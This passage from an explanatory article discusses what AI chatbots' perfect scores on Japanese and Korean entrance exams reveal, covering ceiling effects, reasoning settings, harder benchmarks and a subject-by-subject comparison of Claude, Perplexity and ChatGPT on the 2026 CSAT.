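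Such decisions make written exams weaker evidence. Neither group of graders worked for the university, and a point or two on each question depends on judgement. The January scores don't have this problem, because anyone with the answer key would get the same total.

### What full marks leave open

A full score sets a lower limit on ability but no upper limit. Test designers often describe the chance of a correct answer as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)), where a is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 95% when ability is 3 units higher, and 99.8% when it is 6 units higher. If a person gets some items right and some wrong, one value of a fits the results best, but if every answer is right, a higher value always fits slightly better, so the estimate goes to infinity.

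Pyeon and colleagues tested 24 models that differed greatly in size and price on the Korean mathematics exam. One of the smallest, gpt-oss-20B, scored 95.7, equivalent to 44 of the 46 questions, at a cost of about one cent. A far larger model could get at most two more questions right. An exam like this can identify weak models but can't rank the strong ones. Japan's January exam had the same limitation in Mathematics I and A, where three models tied at 100.

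Harder tests show the model's limits better. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 Thinking again reached the maximum on the Tokyo exam and came within a percentage point of it on HMMT. On FrontierMath, it failed to solve most of the problems even in the easier tiers. It could therefore reliably solve problems well beyond the level of any school exam, but not expert-level mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, OpenAI reported a score of 34.5% without tools.

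Full marks on the nine papers don't mean the model will be as reliable on easier, everyday questions. Exam writers make sure that each item has exactly one defensible answer and that the candidate has the information to find it, and most everyday questions come with no such guarantee. OpenAI also checked the model's answers to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT queries for factual errors. Without web search, 88.0% of the responses were free of errors, so about one in eight contained at least one. This isn't comparable with an error rate per exam item, because a long response contains many claims.

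There is no equivalent of the Tokyo mathematics paper for politics and economics or for Informatics I, so the model may have been barely good enough for full marks in these subjects or far better than necessary.

### Versions and settings

Most people who read that ChatGPT got full marks will use it with different settings from LifePrompt's, and often a different version. Pyeon and colleagues measured how much settings can matter by changing only those of GPT-5. It scored 82.6 with little reasoning, equivalent to 38 of the 46 questions, and 100 with more reasoning, which used four to five times as many tokens. The models they tested also did better when given questions as text rather than as images, which makes LifePrompt's full marks from images of the Tokyo exam a little more impressive.

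GPT-5.2 has the same kind of setting, and OpenAI turns reasoning off by default for developers who access the model directly. Anyone who sent it the January mathematics papers without changing that default would be testing something quite different from the GPT-5.2 Thinking reported to have earned full marks.

Ordinary users might encounter differences like those in Jung's trial with the November 2026 CSAT, here broken down by subject.

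| Chatbot | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid, high effort | 28 of 28 | 46 of 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 of 28 | 44 of 46 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 of 28 | 32 of 46 |

ChatGPT gave 34 answers in mathematics, and 32 of them (94%) were right. Its score looks poor because it marked another 12 as unconfirmed. A candidate filling in a mark sheet would have guessed at those 12 and probably gained a few points.

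Some of the difference came from how each chatbot handled the files. The formulas in the PDF turned into garbled text. By its own account, Claude converted the pages to images and read the questions from those. It also wrote short Python programs to check two probability questions by listing every possible case. Perplexity left two questions blank, one about a chart and one about the graph of a function, because it couldn't recover them from the PDF. It got one other question wrong, on the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism.

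The trial shows that a newer chatbot isn't automatically a better test-taker. The free version of ChatGPT did worse on school mathematics in November 2026 than GPT-5.2 Thinking had done in January, although the exams, settings and tools differed. Claude and Perplexity had the same PDFs and avoided most of ChatGPT's problems, so its low score reflects the free product and its settings more than the difficulty of the questions.
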